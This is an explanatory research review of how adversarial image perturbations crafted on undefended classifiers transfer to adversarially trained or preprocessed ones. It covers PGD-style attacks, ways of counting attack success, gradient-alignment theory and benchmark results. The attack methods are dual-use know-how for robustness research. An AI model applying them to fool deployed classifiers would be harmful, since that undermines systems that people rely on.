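# Whether adversarial examples crafted on undefended classifiers still fool defended ones

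## What are a transferred attack and a defended classifier, and how is success counted?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. For example, a photograph of a dog with a faint pattern added may be labelled "cat". Making one is fairly easy for an attacker who has a copy of the classifier. An attacker without a copy can make the example on a different classifier, and it will often fool the target classifier too. This is called transfer, and it means that keeping a classifier secret does not protect it.

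The two main defences are training the classifier on adversarial examples and cleaning up each image before the classifier receives it. Attack researchers, however, have mostly crafted their examples on classifiers with no defence. Whether those examples still fool a defended classifier depends partly on the classifiers and partly on how success is calculated.

### How an attack changes an image

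A classifier is a function $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It takes an image $x$, stored as a list of brightness values between 0 and 255, and gives each possible label a probability. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. Much of the evidence on transfer comes from two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet has photographs in a thousand classes.

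The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a classifier with parameters $\theta$ does on an image $x$ whose true label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true label. For a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier assigns 90% to "dog" and about 2.3 if it assigns 10%. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter or pixel. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to adjust them and lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, to change the image and raise the loss.

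With no limit on the walk, the attacker could simply paint over the dog. So researchers set a perturbation budget, ε. If $\delta$ is the difference between the altered image and the original, the attacker must keep $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

An attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than the budget, ε. A budget of 8/255 lets each brightness value move up to eight levels in either direction. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, following RobustBench, a public benchmark of defences. Other transfer experiments on ImageNet allow 16/255, so their success rates are not comparable with those measured at 4/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues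 (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a budget above half the brightness range lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It looks for the image within the budget that has the highest loss, by repeating one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

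From the inside out, one step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image $x_t$.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, so that every brightness value will move by the same amount whatever the size of its gradient.
3. Multiply by the step size $\alpha$ and add the result to the image.
4. Project ($\Pi_\epsilon$): clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep everything between 0 and 255.

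The attack starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget, and runs for a fixed number of steps. For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2, a brightness value of 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the sign stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128.

Two relatives of PGD turn up constantly in transfer experiments. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. The momentum method (MI-FGSM), which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced, takes several steps but follows the sign of a running sum of past gradients,

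$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1},$$

where $\mu$ sets how much of the past to keep and the denominator, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, puts each step's gradient on the same scale.

As written, these attacks are all untargeted, which means they succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, which is harder. "Targeted" refers to this chosen label, whereas the "target" is the classifier the attacker wants to fool.

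### What the attacker has access to

PGD needs a gradient, so the attacker must have the parameters of some classifier. In a white-box attack, that classifier is the target itself. In a query-based attack, the attacker cannot see the target's parameters but can send it images, read the probabilities or just the labels it returns, and adjust the image accordingly. In a transfer-only attack, the attacker runs PGD on a surrogate, another classifier whose parameters they have, and sends the finished image to the target. They don't use the target's parameters or outputs to craft the image.

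The term "black-box" needs care because its meaning varies between papers. Dong and colleagues use it for transfer without queries, whereas Fenaux and colleagues reserve it for attacks that query the target.

Transfer is arguably the most realistic of these threats. Owners can keep parameters secret and cap the number of queries, as Fenaux and colleagues argue, but neither measure stops an image made beforehand on a surrogate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, add that an attacker who sends no failed attempts gives the target's owner little to flag. Transfer is a weak test of a defence, though. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the target are. A classifier may resist every example made on a dissimilar surrogate and still be fooled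 by many others. Researchers look for those with adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence.

### What makes a classifier defended

An undefended classifier comes out of ordinary training, which adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss on real images small. Adversarial training averages something else. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

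The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss for a given image and fixed parameters. The defender chooses the parameters to make the average (written $\mathbb{E}$) of these worst-case losses as small as possible, which is the outer minimum.

In practice, nobody solves the inner problem exactly. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD, taking seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 from a random start. They then took an ordinary training step on the altered images instead of the originals. They repeated this throughout training, so the attack always ran against the latest version of the classifier.

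To check whether PGD comes close enough to the true maximum, they restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks will not find a much higher loss. For the outer minimisation, they rely on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the worst-case image gives a valid downhill direction for the whole objective. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for their networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

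Any assurance the objective gives covers only the perturbations that the maximum is taken over. A classifier with low loss everywhere within 8/255 of an image is safe from changes to that image of up to that size. The objective gives no such assurance for changes of 16/255, or for changes in lighting or texture that alter many pixel values by large amounts.

Input preprocessing leaves the classifier $f$ unchanged and first applies a transformation $t$ to the image $x$ to try to remove the perturbation, so the defended system computes $f(t(x))$. The transformation can be simple, such as rounding brightness values, or complex, such as purification, in which a generative model (today usually a diffusion model) rebuilds a clean version of the image.

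### The four pairings

Surrogate and target can each be defended or undefended, which gives four combinations.

| Surrogate | Target | The attacker's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | No defence on either side; the classic demonstration of transfer |
| Undefended | Defended | The central case: the attacker ignores the defence or does not know of it |
| Defended | Undefended | The attacker prepared for a defence that is not there |
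| Defended | Defended | The attacker knows or guesses that there is a defence, and matches it |

Two recent studies cover all the combinations of undefended and defended surrogates and targets. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested a selection of surrogates and targets drawn from 36 network designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Both studies found that the surrogate's training strongly affects what transfers.

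This report focuses on undefended surrogates paired with defended targets because so many published results describe that pairing. Fenaux and colleagues list nine earlier works that benchmark attacks using only undefended surrogates. The pairing is also the cheapest option for an attacker, since ordinary pretrained classifiers are free to download. With preprocessing defences, the surrogate is often the same classifier that sits behind the transformation, so researchers make the examples on $f$ and test them on $f(t(x))$.

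### Counting success

Suppose a researcher has a batch of attacked images and a defended target to try them on. The simplest measure is accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the target still labels correctly. Awad and colleagues report this, so in their results a low number means a strong attack. The attack success rate is usually the same measurement turned over. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define it as the share of attacked images that the target mislabels:

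$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}) \ne y_i\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of attacked images, and the bracket is 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise. The formula counts a mistake even if the target would also have misclassified the original image. The third measure, the rise in error, accounts for this by subtracting the error on the same images without an attack from the error on the attacked images.

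These can differ widely. In an invented example, a defended target misclassifies 28 of 100 clean images before the attack and 30 after it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Attack success rate | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Rise in error | 30 − 28 | 2 points |

In the ImageNet experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, adversarial examples crafted on undefended surrogates raised the average error of defended targets from 28.34% to 30.04%. A paper could truthfully report this result as a 30% success rate or as an increase in error of about 2 percentage points. The 30% figure makes the defence look much weaker, but the increase is a more accurate measure of the attack's effect because the defended classifiers already misclassified about 28% of the unaltered images.

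Fenaux and colleagues use "accuracy degradation" in some places for the total error under attack and in others for the rise in error, so readers have to check which one a given percentage refers to.

This confusion affects defended targets most, since defences tend to reduce accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the undefended targets in the same study mislabel about 6% of clean images and the defended ones about 12%. A raw success rate counts those extra errors as successes for the attack.

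The rise in error has its own weakness because it is a net figure. A perturbation occasionally corrects a label the classifier had got wrong, so a rise of 2 points might mean two new mistakes per 100 images, or five new mistakes and three corrections. A few of the rises that Fenaux and colleagues recorded are slightly negative, which shows that such corrections happen.

Some researchers also change the denominator. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) counts only the examples that fooled the surrogate, and defines the "untargeted transfer rate" as the share of those that also fool the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a rate of this kind alongside the error over all the images. If the attack in the invented example fooled the surrogate on 60 images, and the target got 21 of those wrong, the transfer rate would be 35%. This rate still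 includes images that the target would have mislabelled without the attack. The effect of the choice of denominator depends on the attack. In one test by Dong and colleagues, single-step FGSM fooled its own surrogate on 72.3% of images, while ten steps fooled it on all of them, so the two denominators were the same.

Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that every classifier labelled correctly without an attack. They tested seven classifiers, four with ordinary training and three with a form of adversarial training, on 1,000 such images from ImageNet. Because the error starts at zero, there are no earlier mistakes for an attack to correct, and the attack success rate equals the rise in error. In the invented example, the researcher would drop the 28 images that the target gets wrong and keep 72. If the attack makes the target mislabel two of those, the success rate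 and the rise in error are both 2 in 72, or 2.8%.

The filter removes the defended target's own errors from the count only if the target, and not just the undefended classifiers, must label each image correctly. The filter also removes difficult images near the border between two labels, which are probably the easiest to push into a wrong label. The 2.8% therefore applies to images that the target classifies well, and the same attack may change a somewhat larger share of correct answers on a less selected set.

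## Why do adversarial examples transfer, and what does adversarial training change?

An attacker who runs PGD on a surrogate uses the surrogate's gradient alone. The resulting image fools the target only if the same changes also raise the target's loss enough to change its predicted label.

### How much the target's loss rises

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels of an image $x$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's loss $L_t$ at the same image. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

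$$L_t(x+\delta) \approx L_t(x) + \langle \delta, g_t \rangle,$$

where the inner product $\langle \cdot,\cdot \rangle$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss near the image as a straight slope and ignores any curvature.

The attacker makes the same approximation for the surrogate and looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximizes $\langle \delta, g_s \rangle$. Since the ℓ∞ budget limits each brightness value separately, the best choice is to move every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. So $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$, which is the FGSM step. Putting this into the target's loss gives the rise under a transferred attack:

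$$\Delta L_t \approx \epsilon\,\langle \mathrm{sign}(g_s), g_t \rangle = \epsilon\,\|g_t\|_1 \cdot A, \qquad A = \frac{\langle \mathrm{sign}(g_s), g_t \rangle}{\|g_t\|_1}$$

Here $\|g_t\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, measures how sensitive the target is. $A$ measures how well the surrogate's signs agree with the target's gradient, and lies between −1 and 1. In a white-box attack the signs agree everywhere, so $A = 1$. Suppose an image had only three brightness values, the target's gradient was (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), and the surrogate's signs were (+, −, −). The rise would be ε(0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2) = 0.6ε, compared with 1.0ε for the white-box attack, so $A$ would be 0.6.

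Real values of $A$ can be much lower and still matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, three for each pixel. If the target's gradient is spread evenly over them, random signs typically give an $A$ with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.02, and are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. A surrogate with an $A$ of 0.1 has about five times the effect, and it raises the loss.

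Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked through this derivation, mainly for budgets on the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). In that case the agreement term is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\cos(g_s, g_t) = \frac{\langle g_s, g_t \rangle}{\|g_s\|_2\,\|g_t\|_2}$$

Most researchers who measure gradient similarity report this cosine even when their attacks use an ℓ∞ budget, so it is a stand-in for $A$.

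To test the two factors, Demontis and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using separate sets of 5,900 digits for surrogates and targets. For each type of classifier, they compared a strongly regularized version with a weakly regularized one. Regularization is a training penalty that favours simpler solutions. The strongly regularized versions had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Across pairs of classifiers, transferred attacks tended to come closer to white-box attacks when the cosine was higher. However, gradient size was a poor guide to vulnerability across different types of classifier. A logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

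They also identified a third influence, the stability of the surrogate. If retraining the surrogate on a new sample of the same data changes its loss a lot, its adversarial examples tend to transfer worse. That makes sense because a gradient that depends heavily on one particular training sample is unlikely to match another classifier's.

The formula helps explain why swapping surrogate and target often changes the transfer rate, which had counted against explanations based only on how similar the two classifiers are. The cosine is the same in both directions, but the formula uses only the target's gradient size.

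The formula does not predict whether a particular image will fool the target, because a rise in loss changes the label only if the image crosses one of the target's decision boundaries, the borders between regions with different labels. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits and tried them on 100 targets that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting parameters. The share of targets fooled varied little among examples made from the same image (a standard deviation of 0.02) and much more across the whole set (0.18). Whether an example transferred therefore depended more on the original image than on the particular perturbation. Their attack stopped close to the surrogate's boundary, so the numbers may differ for attacks like PGD that push further past it.

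### How adversarial training changes the two factors

Adversarial training works directly on the size of the gradient. Under the same approximation, the inner maximum of its objective becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

So the defender minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the classifier's own gradient. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that, as expected, the gradient entries of ImageNet classifiers cluster much more tightly around zero with adversarial training.

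A small loss gradient alone doesn't make a classifier safe. The gradient of cross-entropy is also small when a classifier is very confident, and the loss may still climb steeply a little further from the image. This is one reason adversarial training uses several PGD steps instead of only penalizing the gradient at the original image.

Adversarial training seems to change $A$, but only as a side effect, because the penalty has no term for agreement with other classifiers. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) computed the cosine between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of adversarially trained targets were closer to those of adversarially trained surrogates than to those of undefended ones, even when the surrogate had a very different design and size.

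Adversarial training therefore weakens attacks from an undefended surrogate in two ways, and the effects multiply. As a hypothetical example, if it cut both the size of the target's gradient and its agreement with the surrogate's to a third of their original values, the rise in loss would shrink to a ninth.

### Why separately trained classifiers agree at all

The calculation takes the gradients as given, so it does not explain why two classifiers with different parameters, and often different designs, respond to the same perturbation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that both have learned the same patterns from the data, including patterns that people do not see.

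They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two possible labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

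A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse it within the perturbation budget.

Ordinary training encourages a classifier to use predictive features, whether or not they mean anything to people. Adversarial training computes the loss on inputs the attacker has perturbed. A non-robust feature may indicate the wrong label in those inputs, so the classifier learns to ignore it.

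### A worked example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small mathematical model in which all of this happens exactly. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. For example, there might be 100 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 times the label and variance 1, so the sign of any one of them matches the label only about 62% of the time.

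Averaging all 100 is far more reliable. The average has mean 0.3 times the label and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. It has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with a budget of 0.6 per feature can shift every weak feature by 0.6 against the label, which moves the mean of their average from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label. The classifier is then right only if the average lands more than three standard deviations from its new mean, toward the label, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The same shift reduces the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, so its sign stays the same.

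| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after shifting the weak features by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the 100 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Weights all 101 features to minimize ordinary error | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

The middle row shows that the most accurate classifier possible fails almost as badly as plain averaging, so averaging is not an unfairly weak example. Tsipras and colleagues prove a more general result for this model. If an attacker can shift each feature by at least 0.6, a classifier with an error rate of $r$ without attack has an accuracy of at most $19r$ under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack. They also prove that, for a common type of linear classifier and with the weak features made slightly stronger, ordinary training leads to the fragile solution and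 adversarial training leads to reliance on the strong feature.

Adversarial examples therefore transfer between classifiers trained in the ordinary way, because one trained on a new sample will rely on the same weak features and be fooled by the same shift. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has no gradient along the weak ones, while the averaging classifier has a gradient only along those, so $A$ is zero between the two and adversarial examples don't transfer.

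That separation is much cleaner than in real images. In the model, no attack with a budget below 1 fools an adversarially trained classifier, whereas the most robust ImageNet classifier that Djilani and colleagues tested is about 60% accurate under a standard set of strong attacks. The model also implies that examples made on the strong-feature classifier should not fool the averaging one. Yet Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that examples made on an adversarially trained surrogate with a budget of 16/255 caused undefended ImageNet classifiers to misclassify 76% of images, compared with 44% for examples made on an undefended surrogate. Undefended classifiers use some of the robust features in real images, and a large enough budget can alter those features.

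Two more simplifications matter for transfer. The classifiers are linear, so a surrogate's gradient is the same everywhere and an attack can't overfit to local variations in it. Every undefended classifier also has the same 100 weak features to learn, so the classifiers are certain to agree, whereas two real networks may learn different subsets of a much larger set of features.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

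Whether real images contain useful non-robust features is an empirical question, and Ilyas and colleagues tested it with an unusual training set:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another label, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an undefended classifier labels it "cat".
3. Store the image with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

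Researchers perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that one classifier would assign them randomly chosen labels, then trained a second classifier on those images and labels. The second classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on unmodified images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. This suggests that the perturbations did not exploit only oddities of the first classifier, since those should have taught the second nothing useful about unmodified images.

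A second, harder version gave all images of one class the same wrong label, for example labeling every dog a cat. The visible content now perfectly predicted the wrong label, so a classifier that learned from it would do worse than chance on the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% for the first version and 64.4% for the second. The perturbations evidently contained information that also applies to unaltered images.

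In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image to keep only the features an adversarially trained classifier responds to. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's last internal layer gave nearly the same values as for the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they used an undefended classifier to rebuild the images instead, the newly trained classifier had good accuracy without an attack but almost no robustness to one. So vulnerability depends on the features in the training data as well as on the training method.

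The evidence linking this to transfer is weaker. They trained five network designs on the harsher relabelled set, made with an undefended ResNet-50 (a widely used image network). The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from this set. The pattern fits the theory, but there are only five data points, and a design similar to ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

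Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, so non-robust features can't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of parameters. This objection does little to weaken the non-robust features account of transfer and may even support it, since examples that exploit one classifier's blind spots should not fool others.

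Gabriel Goh raised a different problem. With random relabelling, a perturbation might add a trace of robust features for the new label, and the new classifier might learn from those. Goh found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. It does not explain the harsher version well, because there the robust features of the original image consistently indicate the wrong label.

The remaining dispute is about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that useful features should also let a network learn good general representations of images, tests this by training on non-robust features alone, and concludes that they are not real features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather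 than to meaningless quirks of a dataset. If so, the line between robust and non-robust features is not sharp, which would also help to explain why the two kinds of classifier are much more separate in the toy model than in practice.

### Adversarial sensitivity maps

Measuring agreement with a cosine requires a gradient from both systems, and some defences do not supply a usable one. JPEG compression rounds values, so it has no meaningful slope, and purifiers that add random noise give a different gradient on every run. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore devised adversarial sensitivity maps, which label each brightness value of an image with one of three numbers. For a classifier with gradient $g$ and a small threshold $\tau$ (they used $10^{-5}$), the label is

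$$m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |g_i| \le \tau \\ +1 & \text{if } g_i > \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } g_i < -\tau \end{cases}$$

A map records where a small change affects the loss and in which direction, but not how strongly. The similarity between two classifiers is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images.

For purifiers, the method uses no gradients. It adds random noise to an image five times, moving each brightness value up or down by 16/255, and compares each purified result with the purified original. A location gets 0 if the output there never changes by more than 2/255. It gets −1 if the output always changes by more than that and always in the same direction, even though the noise there went both ways. Every other location gets +1, which marks where an attacker's changes could still get through.

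Their other reason for the maps is that a cosine over full gradients counts every pixel, although adversarially trained classifiers ignore many of them. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because entries near zero add almost nothing to a cosine. The maps have a larger effect by counting every entry above the threshold equally. This suits ℓ∞ attacks, in which only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter, but it discards the sizes of the target's gradient entries, which matter in the first-order formula. A fixed threshold also produces more zeros for a classifier with smaller gradients, even if its gradients have the same pattern.

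Among four undefended and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, map similarity was positive for every pair of adversarially trained classifiers and near zero for every other pair. PGD attacks also transferred better between adversarially trained classifiers than from undefended surrogates to adversarially trained targets. The map results thus agree with the cosines reported by Djilani and colleagues on how an undefended surrogate differs from a defended target.

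The near-zero similarity between pairs of undefended classifiers is hard to reconcile with the idea that they all learn the same weak patterns. Perhaps they agree only slightly, so attackers need a large budget or a more elaborate method to exploit that agreement.

All the purifier pairs also had positive similarity, but those figures are harder to interpret. If two purifiers both smooth a location, each gets −1 there, which counts as agreement in the cosine similarity even though neither is vulnerable at that point. The purifier maps also don't show which changes would alter the classifier's label. High similarity could therefore mean shared weaknesses, shared strengths or both.

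### Which parts rest on experiments and which on correlation

The best causal evidence comes from varying the surrogate's training. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used the same targeted attacks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, on ResNet-50 surrogates whose adversarial training budgets ranged from zero upwards. Against VGG16, an undefended network with a different architecture, success rose from 40.0% with an undefended surrogate to 78.8% with a slightly robust one (an ℓ2 training budget of 0.1), then fell to 62.4% at a training budget of 1. Against adversarially trained targets, examples from the undefended surrogate did not transfer, and success rose as the surrogate became more robust.

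Little but the training budget varied, so it is safe to conclude that adversarial training of the surrogate causes the change in transfer. The reason has to be inferred. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every undefended network, while a very robust one ignores many of the features that undefended targets rely on. To support this, they tested whether changes to a network's internal features would transfer, as well as changes to its final label. Feature changes transferred well from slightly robust networks and poorly from undefended ones, which again suggests that undefended classifiers share less than the simplest version of the theory implies.

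Jiang and Chen varied the attack. Many transfer attacks randomly shrink and pad the image at every step, because averaging over the resized versions is thought to remove quirks of the surrogate. On ImageNet, this raised average success from 44.0% to 58.6% with an undefended surrogate but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained one. Their measurements suggest that resizing distorts both surrogates' gradients by a similar amount, but that the adversarially trained surrogate's gradient has little noise to average away. They present this as a possible mechanism, and the reversal did not appear on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes.

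The relabelling experiment is also causal. It shows that perturbations can contain generalizable information, but it does not measure how much of the transfer between two given classifiers comes from that information.

The evidence that gradient agreement matters for transfer to defended classifiers is mostly correlational. Demontis and colleagues deliberately varied regularization, which supports an effect of gradient size, but their targets included no adversarially trained network. Researchers had likewise tested five of the ten theories of transfer that Djilani and colleagues list on undefended targets only. The later cosines and sensitivity maps cover defended classifiers, but adversarial training changes gradient size, noise and features at once. None of these studies varies the gradient agreement between two classifiers while keeping their accuracy and gradient sizes the same, as a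 causal test would require.

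## How often do transferred examples fool adversarially trained classifiers?

Adversarial examples crafted on an undefended surrogate seldom fool adversarially trained classifiers when the perturbation budget is small. On ImageNet at 4/255, they raise the error of defended targets by less than two percentage points on average. Examples crafted on a defended surrogate raise it two to four times as much, although the targets still classify most images correctly. Larger budgets raise the error further and may also change which surrogate works best against an undefended target.

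### The largest comparison

Fenaux and colleagues collected 190 pretrained classifiers and dropped nine that did not work with every attack. They used 18 of the remaining 181 as surrogates and attacked the other 163. These targets included 12 undefended and 66 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, and 68 undefended and 17 defended ones for ImageNet. The defended classifiers came from RobustBench, where most entries use some form of adversarial training. The published averages do not separate adversarially trained classifiers from those with other defences.

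The nine attacks had perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. One was AutoAttack, the standard set of strong attacks that RobustBench uses for its rankings. Most of the others were designed for transfer. For example, Admix blends other pictures into the image before computing each gradient, and VNI-FGSM corrects each step for how much the gradient varies between steps. LGV keeps training the surrogate and attacks the resulting series of networks.

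The defended surrogates are the least robust, the median and the most robust of the defended classifiers, ranked by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. The table gives the rise in error, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
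| Least robust defended | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Most robust defended | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

On average, an attacker does best with a defended surrogate if the target is defended and an undefended one if it is not.

An attack's success against undefended targets poorly predicts its success against defended ones. With undefended surrogates on CIFAR-10, LGV raised the error of undefended targets by 92.5 points, more than any other attack, but raised the error of defended targets by only 3.1. OPS, which transforms the input image, was the most effective attack on defended targets, but it raised their error by only 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on ImageNet.

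Changing the surrogate helped the stronger attacks most. VNI-FGSM had raised the average error of defended CIFAR-10 targets by 3.4 points. With the median defended surrogate, it raised their error by 17.2 points, from 12.3% to 29.5%. This was the largest rise any attack achieved on defended targets, but the CIFAR-10 targets still labelled about 70% of the attacked images correctly.

Two attacks, BIA and SSAH, were exceptions to the matching rule. They did slightly better against defended ImageNet targets with an undefended surrogate, but neither raised the error by more than 1.5 points with any surrogate. LGV was unusually effective against undefended targets when it used a defended surrogate. Even with the median defended surrogate, it raised the error of undefended CIFAR-10 targets by 85.9 points. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that LGV's extra training, which includes no adversarial examples,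 reduces the surrogate's robustness, which would make it more like an undefended one.

### How much did earlier tests understate the threat?

Fenaux and colleagues argue that tests using only undefended surrogates have understated the damage to defended targets by a factor of up to 3.73. That figure compares the best attack of each kind on CIFAR-10. VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate did 17.19 points of damage, while OPS with an undefended one did 4.61. The corresponding factor for ImageNet is 2.15.

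Two other ratios in their text do not match their tables. They describe VNI-FGSM's improvement with a defended surrogate as roughly fourfold on CIFAR-10 and 3.86-fold on ImageNet. The tables show rises from 3.40 to 17.19 points and from 1.67 to 8.07, which are factors of 5.1 and 4.8, so the text makes their case look weaker than it is. They probably divided the added damage by the original damage, (17.19 − 3.40) / 3.40 ≈ 4.1, whereas for the 3.73 they divided the new total by the old one.

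The factor of 3.73 also depends on subtracting the mistakes that targets make without an attack. Total error in the same CIFAR-10 comparison is 29.47% against 16.89%, a factor of only 1.7. The difference is 12.6 mistakes per 100 images, which sounds less alarming than the factor of 3.73.

A test with an undefended surrogate fairly measures the success of an attacker who ignores the defence, but it is a bad estimate of the most that a transfer attack can do. Papers that present it as a measure of the defence's strength are open to the criticism that they understate how well transfer attacks can work.

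### Is a more robust surrogate a better one?

Transferred examples clearly work better against defended targets when the surrogate has some defence too, but it is less clear whether a more robust surrogate helps further. In the table above, the surrogate with median robustness and the most robust surrogate each do better on one dataset.

Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, split the ranking into ten equal bands and picked one classifier at random from each. They used each of the ten as a surrogate to attack all the other defended classifiers. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its attack success was between −0.5 and 0.5, so they conclude that robustness is not a significant factor.

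Ten surrogates are too few for a firm conclusion, because a correlation across ten data points has to exceed about 0.63 in size before the usual statistical test can distinguish it from zero. These results are therefore compatible with no relationship or a moderate one. The main experiment suggests a possible threshold, since the least robust surrogate was clearly worse for most of the strong attacks, while the median and most robust surrogates differed little. For VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the figures were 10.3 points for the least robust surrogate, 17.2 for the median and 15.6 for the most robust.

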